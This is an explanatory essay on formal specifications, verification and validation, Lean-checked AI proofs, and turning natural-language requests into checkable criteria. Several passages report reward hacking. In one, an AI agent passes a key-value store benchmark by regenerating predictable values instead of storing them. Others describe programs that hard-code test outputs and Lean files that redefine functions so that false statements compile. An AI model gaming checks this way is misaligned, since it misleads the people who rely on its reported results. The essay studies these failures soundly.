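# Formal specification of success criteria for AI systems and natural-language objectives

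## What is a specification, and what does meeting one show?

A specification is a statement of which system behaviours or outputs are acceptable, or of how they rank against one another. Engineers write specifications for bridges as well as software, mostly in ordinary language. A formal criterion is a specification written in a language with fixed syntax and meaning, such as logic or a programming language, so whether something meets it does not depend on anyone's interpretation. Computer scientists have long used formal criteria to prove programs correct. They matter for AI because people describe what they want from a system in words, but the procedures that train and check it require criteria that can be computed.

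The intended goal is what the people concerned want, whether or not anyone has written it down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* gives the example of customers who want a phone app that filters out annoying calls from call centres. A specification might require the app to keep a blacklist of numbers, update it every few days, look up each incoming call and block it on a match. Verification is checking that the system meets its specification (have we built the system right?). Validation is checking that the specification matches the intended goal (have we built the right system?). AI safety researchers took both terms from systems engineering, and they often extend validation to include checking the finished system and considering the needs of society as well as the user. The call filter could pass verification but fail validation if it blocked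 every number on the list while the call centres rang from new numbers each morning.

An evaluator is anything that applies a criterion to a case, such as a proof checker, a test suite, a person or another AI system. A proof covers all inputs, whereas a test suite tries only finitely many.

### One request, two readings

*Intent Formalization* (Shuvendu Lahiri, 2026) gives the example request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates", which can reasonably be read in two ways. For the list [1,2,3,2,4], one reader keeps a single copy of each number and gets [1,2,3,4], while another removes every number that occurs more than once and gets [1,3,4].

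Each reading has a short formal condition. In these conditions, X is the input list, Y is the output, and count(v, L) is the number of times the value v occurs in the list L.

- Keep one copy: for every value v, count(v, Y) = 1 if count(v, X) ≥ 1, and count(v, Y) = 0 otherwise.
- Drop whatever repeats: for every value v, count(v, Y) = 1 if count(v, X) = 1, and count(v, Y) = 0 otherwise.

The conditions differ by one symbol. Lahiri gives a one-line Python program as a typical language model's answer. It goes through the input and stores each value the first time it appears. It is easy to prove that this program meets the keep-one-copy condition. The store starts empty, and at each step the program adds the current value if it is new and otherwise changes nothing. So after any number of steps the store holds exactly the values met so far, once each, which is what the condition requires at the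 end of the list. The proof is correct and holds for every list of integers, but a user who wanted [1,3,4] still has the wrong program, and a more rigorous proof would not have revealed this.

A criterion is too permissive if it accepts unintended behaviour and too strict if it rejects intended behaviour. For that user, the keep-one-copy condition has both faults, because it accepts [1,2,3,4] and rejects [1,3,4]. Often a criterion has only one. Lahiri writes the second reading as a pair of assertions: every value in the output occurs exactly once in the input, and every value that occurs exactly once in the input is in the output. That pair accepts [1,3,4], but it also accepts [1,1,3,4], which contains a duplicate. The counting version above rejects [1,1,3,4] but still accepts [4,3,1]. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the user cares about order, which the request leaves open. Requiring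 ascending order would exclude [4,3,1] but would be too strict on the input [3,2,2,1], where a user who wants the original order expects [3,1].

(The literature's usual words for these properties are "sound" and "complete". Lahiri calls a specification sound when it rejects no valid behaviour and complete when it rejects invalid behaviour; other authors swap the two.)

Code can be checked against a specification, but as Lahiri points out, only the user can judge whether the specification itself is right. So only the user can tell whether a condition has such a fault. Methods for checking a translation from words into logic use tests or short questions to the user as a substitute for the complete intention, which nobody has written down.

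### Correctness is a relation

"Correct", like "taller", needs something to compare against. Peter Ladkin's *Limiting Program Verification* (1996) defines correctness for software as a binary relation between a program and a specification. A program is correct when it fulfils the specification, meaning that a description of the program logically implies the specification. If the specification changes, the same program may stop being correct even though its code hasn't changed.

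A text is a specification because of the role people give it. The philosopher Raymond Turner, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a specification as something with "correctness jurisdiction over an artefact". If a program does not match its specification, programmers revise the program, whereas forecasters revise a weather model that does not match the weather. Turner adds that always revising the program is an idealisation, since people also revise specifications, for instance when they discover that the text did not capture what the client wanted. A specification has authority only while its owners believe it expresses their goal.

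### Smith's argument

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The officers who assessed the threat did not believe it, because international tension was low, Khrushchev was in New York and the system was new. The radar signals were reflecting off the moon, which had risen. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) argued that proving the warning system correct would not have prevented the false alarm.

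Smith argued that a computer acts on descriptions of the world, which its designers write in terms of a model: a selection of the objects and properties they take to matter. The model has to leave things out, or nobody could compute with it. For example, a traffic light that detects cars by their metal leaves cyclists waiting because a bicycle has too little iron. Yet the computer acts in the whole world, including the parts the model omits. A proof of correctness can show that a program agrees with its specification, but it cannot show that the model fits the world, because the designers wrote both the program and the specification in terms of that model. Simulation cannot show this either, because it is built from the same model. Smith added that no theory of how models relate to the world existed, since the branch of logic called model theory covers only how descriptions relate to models.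 Smith wanted computer scientists to say "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

The same paper makes a second, separate argument about the specification itself. Suppose a programmer wants a number C split into factors and specifies that the program must produce A and B such that A × B = C. The program is proved to meet this specification, but given 14, it returns 1 and 14. The programmer adds that neither factor may be 1, and the next version returns −1 and −14. The model is plain arithmetic and fits perfectly, but the specification is too permissive. Smith's example of a contract for a refrigerator is both too permissive and too strict. Its limits on temperature, wattage and volume do not exclude a refrigerator that hurls objects across the kitchen when the door opens, and read literally, they rule out a perfectly good one that the customer has unplugged.

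*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites Smith and names the two problems. The requirement gap is the difference between what stakeholders want and the recorded requirements, and the model gap is the difference between the assumed environment and the real one. In the paper's example, an AI agent was asked to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves values under names and returns them on request. The agent's version had six times the throughput and passed every correctness test. But the agent had detected that the benchmark's values were predictable, and its version regenerated them on demand instead of storing them. This was possible because the written requirements did not include storing what clients send (a requirement gap) and the benchmark's values did not resemble real ones (a model gap). More realistic values would have narrowed the model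 gap but would not have added the missing requirement.

A formula makes the structure exact. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, take it from the software engineers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson. Let R be what the stakeholders require of the world, S the specification, W the assumptions about the environment and P the program. A correct development needs

P ⊨ S and S ∧ W ⊨ R,

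where ⊨ means "guarantees the truth of". Verification concerns the left half. A logician could prove the right half too, and R would still fail in practice if W were false, as it was at Thule, where the designers had not reckoned with the moon. Nor does either half show that R is what anyone wanted.

Ladkin objected that the model–world argument treats every abstraction as if it were a scale model. A model aeroplane in a wind tunnel differs from the real aeroplane and may mislead, but someone who counts five oranges in a bowl leaves out their colour without getting anything wrong. Ladkin also argued that when a system's whole task is a mathematical calculation, its subject matter is mathematics, so the only remaining doubt concerns the hardware. Smith had already allowed that mathematics is special in this way. The objection limits the argument to systems whose goals concern the world outside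 mathematics. It does not remove the problem in the factoring example, because mathematical requirements can also be faulty, as Ladkin accepts.

### Fetzer and the reply

Three years after Smith, the philosopher James Fetzer went further, arguing in *Program Verification* (1988) that no generally applicable, completely reliable method of guaranteeing a program's performance is possible, even in theory. He was disputing a claim by Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, that one can in principle deduce every consequence of running a program from its text. Fetzer answered that "program" can mean either an algorithm or a program running on a machine. Deduction applies to an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a running program causes physical events, which we can predict only from experience and therefore with some uncertainty.

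In *Editorial Process Verification*, an angry letter to the journal, ten verification researchers (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989) denied that their field had ever promised an absolute guarantee. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, replied more calmly in *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989). He imagined a program that controls landings at an airport. One specification covers inputs and outputs, and requires the program to clear an aircraft to land only after the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program meets this specification is a mathematical question about its text. Another specification requires that the aircraft land safely. Whether the program meets that one becomes a mathematical question only within a theory of how pilots, sensors and aircraft behave. Program verification is then applied mathematics, with the same philosophical problems as any other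 applied mathematics.

This seems to answer Fetzer sufficiently. Engineers calculate the load on a beam without a logical guarantee about steel, and McCarthy said that software would be in much better shape if it usually failed because of hardware faults. But this doesn't address Smith's complaint, which was about the theory of pilots and aircraft, and McCarthy conceded that a formal specification may miss what the customer wanted. Nancy Leveson, who had signed the angry letter, later wrote in a column, quoted by the blogger egdaylight, that formal verification can show "only the consistency of two formal models". She also traced virtually all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements.

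### The system and its evaluator

So far, the specification has been a standard for checking a finished program. Modern AI systems are developed differently. Their behaviour follows a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that selects an action or output for each situation. In reinforcement learning, the policy starts out poor and improves by trial. A reward function assigns a number to each step or output, and a training algorithm adjusts the network to raise the expected total. The algorithm receives no other information about what anyone wants, so if the intended goal, or even a carefully written specification, differs from what the reward function rewards, the difference has no influence on training.

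It therefore matters whether a criterion is the specification of the system or of its evaluator. Suppose the system's specification is the drop-whatever-repeats condition and the evaluator is a single test, which returns 1 if the input [1,2,3,2,4] yields [1,3,4] and 0 otherwise. A program that ignores its input and always prints [1,3,4] gets full reward. It violates the system's specification on almost every other list, even though the evaluator meets its own specification. Sion and April describe the same situation for coding agents, AI systems that write a program, run the tests and revise until everything passes. They argue that tests become rewards once passing ends the loop, and that far more programs pass a visible test suite than meet the specification. They measure the effect as the probability of passing the visible tests minus the probability of passing hidden tests drawn from the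 same specification. Goodhart's law is the familiar observation that a measure can lose its value once people or machines optimise for it.

Tests can fail to catch errors even without optimisation. An agent that reads "remove duplicates" as "keep one copy" will write a program that does this and tests that expect [1,2,3,4]. The program will pass because the tests are based on the same misreading. Even an agent that reads the request correctly may test only the cases it thought of. In Sion and April's experiments, the agent's programs were correct, but when the researchers planted 46 faults in the software under test, the agent's tests caught fewer of them than tests written by a verifier that started afresh from the specification.

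There are three ways to give a machine a goal. The first is to write a formula, like the counting conditions above or a reward function that gives one point per game won. The second is to train a scorer by collecting people's judgements of many outputs and fitting a neural network to predict them. The third is to give a language model a text, either as an instruction to follow or as a standard for grading another system's work. One line of logic can specify removing duplicates, but nobody has such a line for "write a considerate reply to this complaint", which is why the other two methods exist. A trained scorer is definite in the sense that the network computes a particular number for every input, but no one wrote down what the number stands for. A text leaves the meaning as open as it was in the original request, so a language model told to "remove duplicates" still has to choose between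 [1,2,3,4] and [1,3,4].

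## When can a formal criterion settle success completely?

A formal criterion is most likely to leave nothing to judgement in mathematics. As Ladkin pointed out, the subject matter of a purely mathematical task is mathematics itself, so there is no outside world for the model to misrepresent. But human referees cannot always settle the informal criterion, "is this a proof?". In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no way of packing spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, twelve referees spent four years on it and ended up 99% certain. Hales then set out to have a computer check the proof, which took until 2014.

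### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. Every statement in Lean is a type, similar to the types that distinguish numbers from text in other programming languages, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. For example, a proof of "if P then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. To check a proof, the computer works out the expression's type and compares it with the statement. People write proofs using many shortcuts, which the larger part of Lean's software translates into a small core language. A small program called the kernel then checks the translated proof step by step. If a shortcut is translated incorrectly or an AI system writes an invalid proof, the kernel should detect the error.

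A reader who only wants to know whether a theorem is true doesn't have to read its proof. They need only trust the kernel, the axioms (what the proof takes for granted), the definitions and the statement. The kernel verifies the proof, but someone still has to validate the definitions and the statement by judging whether they express the theorem that people had in mind.

### One line of statement, 17 million lines of proof

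On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number s (a number with a real and an imaginary part). When the real part of s is greater than 1, the function equals the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend it to every other complex number except 1. The points where the function equals zero give precise information about how the primes are distributed.

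The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The statement is a single line in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the line, which has five clauses:

| Clause | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | For every complex number s, |
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | if the zeta function is zero at s, |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | and s is not −2, −4, −6 and so on (n runs through 0, 1, 2, …), the zeros that were never in question, |
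| `s ≠ 1` | and s is not 1, where zeta has no value but Mathlib has to supply a filler, because a Lean function returns something everywhere, |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of s is exactly one half. |

Reading even this line takes some knowledge of Lean's conventions. Lean rounds down when dividing natural numbers, so 1 / 2 would be 0, but here the division is ordinary because the real part of s is a real number. The line also depends on Mathlib's definition of `riemannZeta`, which depends on further definitions. In Sutherland's files, the Riemann hypothesis and four related statements, with everything they depend on, total 51,692 declarations (Lean's units of definition and proof), and the complete proof has 1,468,418.

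Alpöge and Claude did not write the definition. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that added the zeta function and a statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib. Under the policy in the Lean Community's *Mathlib's values*, experts in the subject and experts in Lean both review new code so that definitions match what a mathematician would expect.

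The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day after the release. It answers four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out nine days earlier in a post on the Xena blog, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The first is whether the statement is the right one, and experts had already vetted Mathlib's version. The second is whether the code compiles, and dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same file. The third is whether the code proves that statement and not a lookalike. To check this, volunteers wrote a separate file that contains only the statement and imports only Mathlib, and two independent programs matched it against Alpöge's theorem. The fourth is whether the proof is valid. Several kernels accepted it, working from an inert export so that no hidden code in the original could interfere.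 Sutherland also found that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, one of which is the axiom of choice. Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, a coding agent from the same company as the prover, but published the files and commands, so anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the fastest check in minutes.

The kernel is itself software, and in August 2026 Lean's developers published two reports on the kind of bug that could let a false proof through. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very effective at finding such bugs. Lean now comes with four extra kernels, since different programs are unlikely to share a bug. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction if set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the kernel and this proof under the supervision of the developer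 Joachim Breitner. A compiler bug could still spoil the result, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a second programming language. Fetzer's doubt about physical machines remains, but it is now very small, because the same fault would have to occur in several programs at once.

### When a calculation is enough

The Jacobian conjecture, posed in 1939, needed much less apparatus. It concerns maps built from polynomials, such as the one that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). Such a map has a Jacobian determinant, calculated from its rates of change, which is 1 everywhere in this example. The conjecture is that whenever the determinant is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map undoes the first. In the example, that second map sends (x, y) to (x − y², y).

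On 19 July 2026 Alpöge posted a counterexample, also found with Claude. A person can confirm such a counterexample by computing the determinant, checking that it is constant, and finding two different points that the map sends to the same place, which shows that the map has no inverse. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that others had verified Alpöge's counterexample by the next morning in London. Terence Tao wrote that month that it was extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. The Riemann hypothesis cannot be proved by a similar check, because it is a claim about infinitely many zeros and checking them one at a time would never finish.

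### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

A Lean file can compile without proving the theorem in its title. The crudest trick is to add an axiom, since Lean lets authors declare their own. A file could declare the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line.

In a subtler case, described in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits got Lean to display a tiny bogus proof as checked. Lean's logical definition and its compiled code gave different results when a program tried to read a piece of text at an absurdly distant position. The definition gave an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Together, these results imply that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement follows from a contradiction. The kernel was not at fault, because the proof relied on a command that makes Lean trust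 compiled code. This command adds an axiom, which appears when Lean lists the proof's axioms.

That listing does not detect altered definitions. Suppose a file defines its own function, names it `riemannZeta` and makes it equal to 1 everywhere. The function has no zeros, so every claim about its zeros is true and can be proved in a line or two. The proof uses no extra axioms, and the kernel correctly accepts it. The theorem looks just like the real one, but the criterion is now far too permissive. Only a comparison with Mathlib's own statement, like the one the volunteers made in November, reveals the change.

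People also get statements wrong by accident. Buzzard's post has a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. It compiles, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This criterion is too strict because the statement is false, so no valid proof could meet it, not even a correct proof of the real theorem. People discover this kind of mistake when they try to prove the statement, but a mistake that makes a theorem easier may go unnoticed.

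When OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Buzzard reports that in about 38 cases (13%), the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, so these cases are incomplete files rather than cheating. The count covers only plain omissions, and for many of the papers nobody had yet systematically compared the Lean statements with the written ones.

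Such comparisons can be a lot of work. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote, and Buzzard had met no one who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If a definition picked out the wrong group, the right one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. But this argument fails if an entry on the list is broad enough to include groups it shouldn't, because that makes the theorem easier to prove.

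### When the problem is a piece of prose

Mathlib has no vetted formal statement of the Yang–Mills problem. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The problem is to prove that the quantum version of the theory exists as rigorous mathematics and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI proof of the first part, existence. A committee of five outside experts, led by the physicist David Gross, accepted it on 10 November. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the committee checked that the Lean formalisation, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. The AI had also written a 1,147-page proof in ordinary language, which the members said they did not claim to fully understand.

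So the experts left the proof to the kernel and judged the statement. That took judgement because the official description, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, is an essay. Several of its words need interpreting:

- *Exists.* A quantum field theory exists, in the mathematical sense, if someone constructs an object that satisfies a list of axioms. The essay mentions "the Wightman (or any other reasonable) axioms", so a reader has to decide which lists are reasonable.
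- *Non-trivial.* A theory whose particles never interact can satisfy such axioms too, and a formal statement needs a condition that excludes it.
- *Yang–Mills.* The axioms describe quantum field theories in general. Something further has to tie the constructed object to this one.
- *On R⁴.* The theory has to fill infinite four-dimensional space. Mathematicians usually start from a finite box and let it grow, and the result might depend on how they do so.

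The last item caused confusion at once. In *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a post written before OpenAI had released any details, a blogger guessed that the result might cover only a small volume. After a commenter corrected this, the blogger still wondered what existence in infinite volume means if one doesn't know enough about the limit to tell whether there is a mass gap. The paper on the proof leaves open whether the limit is unique, according to Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, whose headline is harsher than its contents support. By accepting the proof, the committee in effect read "exists" as not requiring uniqueness.

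This reading has unusual authority because Jaffe, who co-wrote the problem, sat on the committee. He could say what the problem meant, just as only the user can say what a request meant. Witten, the other author, called the proof a "very important milestone". The status of OpenAI's September proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, is less settled. Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* reports that mathematicians dispute whether it answers the original question, though Lean guarantees its logic. Some goals cannot yet be formalised at all. The mathematician Jonathan Shock, quoted by Head Topics, notes that there is no agreed statement of what a theory of quantum gravity would have to prove.

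### Proved and understood

On 11 September 2026 Tao announced a joint declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The signatories accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they object to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark, because a solved problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

A proof used to be a good proxy for a new idea, because a person who solved a famous problem nearly always had to find one, and others could learn it from the proof. Lean makes it possible to have the proof without the idea. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) observed that researchers now use Lean to time-stamp their claim to a theorem before they have written it up in a form they can explain. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge on "presenting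 the world with a complete argument" before mastering the mathematics around it. Prize rules still require more than a certificate. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for the Riemann hypothesis, requires publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians.

De Moura, interviewed by Superinteressante, compared AI to the calculator, which must have upset people who did sums in their heads but was good for humanity. That comparison addresses a worry about lost skills better than it addresses the medallists' concern. A better reply is that people can come to understand a proof after it has been found, and may do so faster when they know it is correct. The Riemann case supports this. Within two days of the release, the mathematician Michael Rubinstein had circulated a draft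 explaining the methods, and on 25 November a 76,000-line version of the proof replaced the original, which had 17 million lines.

The reply makes the declaration less gloomy, but Lean still doesn't test understanding. Both versions prove the same line of Mathlib, so they are equally good by the formal criterion, but a mathematician hoping to learn from the proof would start with the short one.

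## How is a request in ordinary language turned into a formal criterion?

Lahiri uses the term "intent formalization" for automatically translating what a user wants into specifications that a computer can check. A language model usually does the translating. Five experts could take weeks to decide whether one Lean statement expressed the Yang–Mills problem, but programmers ask AI for new code too often for experts to review each request that way.

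The results range from partial to complete. For the request "find the shared elements of two lists", they could be:

- *Tests*, which give the right output for particular inputs. The lists [1,2,3] and [2,3,4] should give [2,3].
- *Runtime assertions*, lines of code that check a condition whenever the program runs, for instance that every value in the output occurs in both lists.
- *Logical contracts*, conditions in a language such as Dafny, whose verifier tries to prove that the program meets them for every possible input.
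- *Domain-specific languages*, which describe one kind of software so fully that a compiler can generate the program from the description.

Lahiri's example of the last kind is 3DGen, which uses AI to translate the prose standards for network data into a specialised language. A verified compiler then produces the code that reads the data. 3DGen has done this for 20 standard formats. Partial specifications can be useful too. Conditions written by language models caught about one in eight bugs in a collection of real bugs from large Java projects.

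### Why the user has to check the translation

*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compares two sets of programs to show why only the user can validate a specification. The first contains every program that meets the specification, and a verifier can test whether a given program belongs to it. The second contains every program the user would accept. No procedure can test whether a program belongs to the second set, because that set is defined by what the user has in mind, and the user may not be able to read code.

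Their example comes from Ansible, a language for managing remote computers from a central one. The request "copy a file from /path/a to /path/b" could mean copying within the remote computer, from the central computer to the remote one, or the other way round. The researchers meant the first, but all six language models they tried wrote code only for the second, perhaps because Ansible's copy command works that way by default.

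Astrogator has the user approve a formal query that reads almost like English, such as `move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt" to remote "/home/user/data.txt"`. The word "remote" makes clear which machine each path is on. On 21 tasks, the verifier confirmed 83% of the correct programs and identified 92% of the incorrect ones. The researchers expect a language model to translate the user's own words into the query, but they did not test that step.

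A user can also approve a wrong query because they don't know the technical detail that makes it wrong. For instance, the Python library numpy is packaged as `python3-numpy` on the operating system Debian. Astrogator's queries therefore use just "numpy", and the system looks up the right package in a knowledge base. The user doesn't have to check the package name, but someone has to build the knowledge base and keep it accurate, which is only practical in a narrow field.

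### Scoring a specification

Some faults in a specification are easy to find automatically, before the user spends any time on it. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) proposed a method for finding them that needs only a few inputs with their correct outputs, and no program. In what follows, φ(x, y) means that the specification accepts output y for input x.

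1. For each known pair (i, o), check that φ(i, o) is true. If it is false, the specification is too strict.
2. Alter each correct output o in several ways, and count the altered outputs that φ rejects. The score is the fraction rejected. A low score means that the specification is too permissive.

Both steps are necessary. A specification that accepts everything passes the first but scores 0 on the second.

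GPT-4 had written a Dafny specification for the shared-elements task, and the experts who reviewed it by hand rated it "strong". It has two conditions, where a and b are the input lists:

- for every x: x in result ⇒ x in a and x in b;
- no value occurs twice in result.

One test has the lists [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10], which share 4 and 5. The specification correctly accepts [4,5] and rejects [6], but it also accepts [4] alone and [5] alone, and its score was 0.6. It accepts the empty list for any inputs, because an empty list contains no value that could break either condition. A program that always returns an empty list would therefore pass verification. Changing ⇒ to ⇔ in the first condition fixes this by also requiring every shared value to be in the result.

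Lahiri scored 64 specifications for short programming exercises, and the scores mostly agreed with the experts' ratings. At least two more specifications labeled "strong" were too permissive. One was for a program that finds the largest difference between any two numbers in a list. It required only that the answer be no smaller than any of the differences, so a program could answer one million for the list [1,2,3]. In a few other cases, the error was in the test. For example, someone had copied the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125, which made a correct specification look too strict.

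The score also depends on which alterations the tool tries. Lahiri's tool alters a list by dropping or inserting an element, so it never tries the right elements in the wrong order. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports that a similar method accepted a specification for filtering odd numbers that did not require the program to preserve their order. *MutDafny* (2025) describes a check that plants faults in the program instead of the output. If the verifier still accepts the faulty program, the specification may be too permissive.

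### Asking about the cases that matter

All these methods need someone who knows what the user wants to supply the correct outputs. TiCoder, a system that Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe, gets this information by asking the user short questions. A language model writes many candidate programs and many tests, and TiCoder runs every test on every candidate. It then asks the user whether a particular test is right, starting with the test that divides the candidates most evenly. If p candidates pass a test and f fail it, the test's score is

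min(p, f) / max(p, f).

A test that splits the candidate programs evenly scores 1, and a test on which they all agree scores 0. If the user says the test is right, TiCoder discards the programs that fail it, and if the user says it is wrong, TiCoder discards the programs that pass it. When the split is even, either answer eliminates half of the candidates.

In the paper's example, a function should accept two lowercase words joined by an underscore, such as aa_bb. Candidate A wrongly allows a capital letter at the start, candidate B wrongly allows aa_bb_cc, and candidate C is correct. One of the model's tests expects the function to accept a capital letter, and only A passes it. Another expects it to accept a second underscore, and both A and B pass. Each of these tests scores ½. At first, A ranks highest because it passes all of the model's tests, and C ranks last. The user then rejects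 both of these tests, which leaves only C.

Fifteen programmers, six from industry and nine from universities, tried TiCoder on three exercises. In each, they had to identify the one correct program among candidates drawn from a set of five. They succeeded 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% when it asked them yes-or-no questions. They also reported less mental effort with the questions, and the time they took did not change significantly. The study does not measure how often TiCoder finds useful questions, because the researchers chose tests that would expose at least one faulty program.

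In another version, participants had to supply the correct output themselves, and their success rate was 64%, not significantly better than 40%. One exercise asked for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. Everyone who saw the answer 0 for [1,2,4,6] agreed with it, but half of those who had to fill in the answer wrote 3, a mistake that eliminates the correct program. So users may give wrong answers about what they want, even if they are the only authority on it.

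Fakhoury and colleagues also ran TiCoder on hundreds of exercises, with a reference solution in place of the user. On one of the two sets, GPT-4's first choice was correct for 67% of exercises before any questions and 82% after one yes-or-no question. The 82% is an upper bound for real users, since a reference solution never gives a wrong answer.

TiCoder can't find a misreading that all the candidates share. If every candidate copied the file from the central computer, as in the Ansible example, a test of where the file came from would score 0, so the user would probably never see it.

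### Formalising twice

When no user is available, an obvious substitute is a vote. The model translates the request many times, a solver (a program that decides logical questions) groups the translations that mean the same, and the largest group wins. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, show how this can fail. Exercise 135 in HumanEval, a standard set of Python exercises, asks for the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. They had the model Qwen3.6-Flash formalise this 30 times. Writing r for the returned value, the two formulas of interest amount to this:

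- Wrong, 8 of 30 samples: r is the last such position, or r = −1.
- Right, 5 of 30 samples: r is the last such position, or r = −1 and there is no such position.

The wrong formula wins the vote. It is too permissive because it accepts −1 for every list. For example, a program that searches backwards and stops one place too early returns −1 for [6,0,1,2,3]. The right answer is 1, counting positions from 0, but the formula lets the program pass.

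Voting fails here because the same model tends to repeat its mistakes across samples, so the samples are not independent. Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, showed how much apparent agreement can come from a shared starting point by formalising the numerical entry conditions for clinical trials twice and having a verifier compare the results. When both attempts started from the same extracted list of facts, they agreed on 50 of 52 documents. When one model worked from the original text each time, once with instructions to be literal and once with instructions to interpret, the two attempts agreed on only 59.3%.

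Dai and colleagues try to make agreement more informative by having the model write in two invented languages:

1. The model writes draft specifications in ordinary logic, and the system keeps ten valid ones.
2. An algorithm cuts the drafts into fragments, which become the vocabulary of a new language. It does this twice, cutting in different places. Each language must be able to express every draft, but the two versions of a draft must differ in structure.
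3. The model formalises the request ten times in each language.
4. The system accepts a specification only if a solver proves it equivalent to one in the other language.

For instance, one language might split "if p then q" into two parts, "if p then …" and a word for q. The other might split it into three, "if … then …" and separate words for p and q. The model can't convert one version into the other by swapping words, so it has to work out the formula again and is less likely to repeat a mistake.

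Dai and colleagues are among the authors who use "sound" and "complete" in the opposite sense to Lahiri:

| | Not too strict | Not too permissive |
|---|---|---|
| Lahiri | sound | complete |
| Dai and colleagues | complete | sound |

They compared their method with voting and with translating each specification back into English and then into logic again. Relative to the better alternative, their method increased the share of accepted specifications that were correct (neither too strict nor too permissive on the available tests) by 12.0% on HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval, and by 42.9% on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems. With GPT-5.4 mini on LiveCodeBench, the share rose from 26% under voting to 50%, so half of the accepted specifications were still too strict or too permissive. But the accepted specifications that weren't too strict were good at catching buggy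 programs. On HumanEval+ they rejected 98.6% of them, while the best alternative managed 92.8%. The gap was wider on LiveCodeBench, at 96.2% against 78.3%.

The method's main drawback is that it accepts no specification for most tasks. It produced one for 29.8% of the HumanEval+ tasks and 8.8% of the LiveCodeBench tasks, compared with 73.3% and 48.8% for voting. But voting must have accepted wrong specifications for many tasks, because the models' first drafts included a correct one for only 39.2% and 13.0%. A wrong specification that people trust is worse for verification than no specification, so the method's low rate is less of a drawback than it appears.

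Using the two languages also makes shared mistakes less common, but does not eliminate them. Among pairs of wrong specifications on HumanEval+, 25.2% had the same meaning when the model wrote both in ordinary logic, compared with 21.9% when it used the two languages. On LiveCodeBench, the figure fell from 10.1% to 5.7%. The specifications in both languages come from the same drafts, so a misreading that dominates the drafts can still go undetected.

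Formalisations sometimes disagree because the request itself is ambiguous. HumanEval's exercise 154 is to check whether a word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside another word, but it doesn't specify the result when the word to be found is empty. In one language, eight of ten formalisations required "false", and in the other, all ten required "true". A vote among the direct translations would have chosen "true" without revealing the ambiguity. Comparing the languages can't show which result the user wants, but it does identify a precise question to ask them.

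### Test suites as specifications

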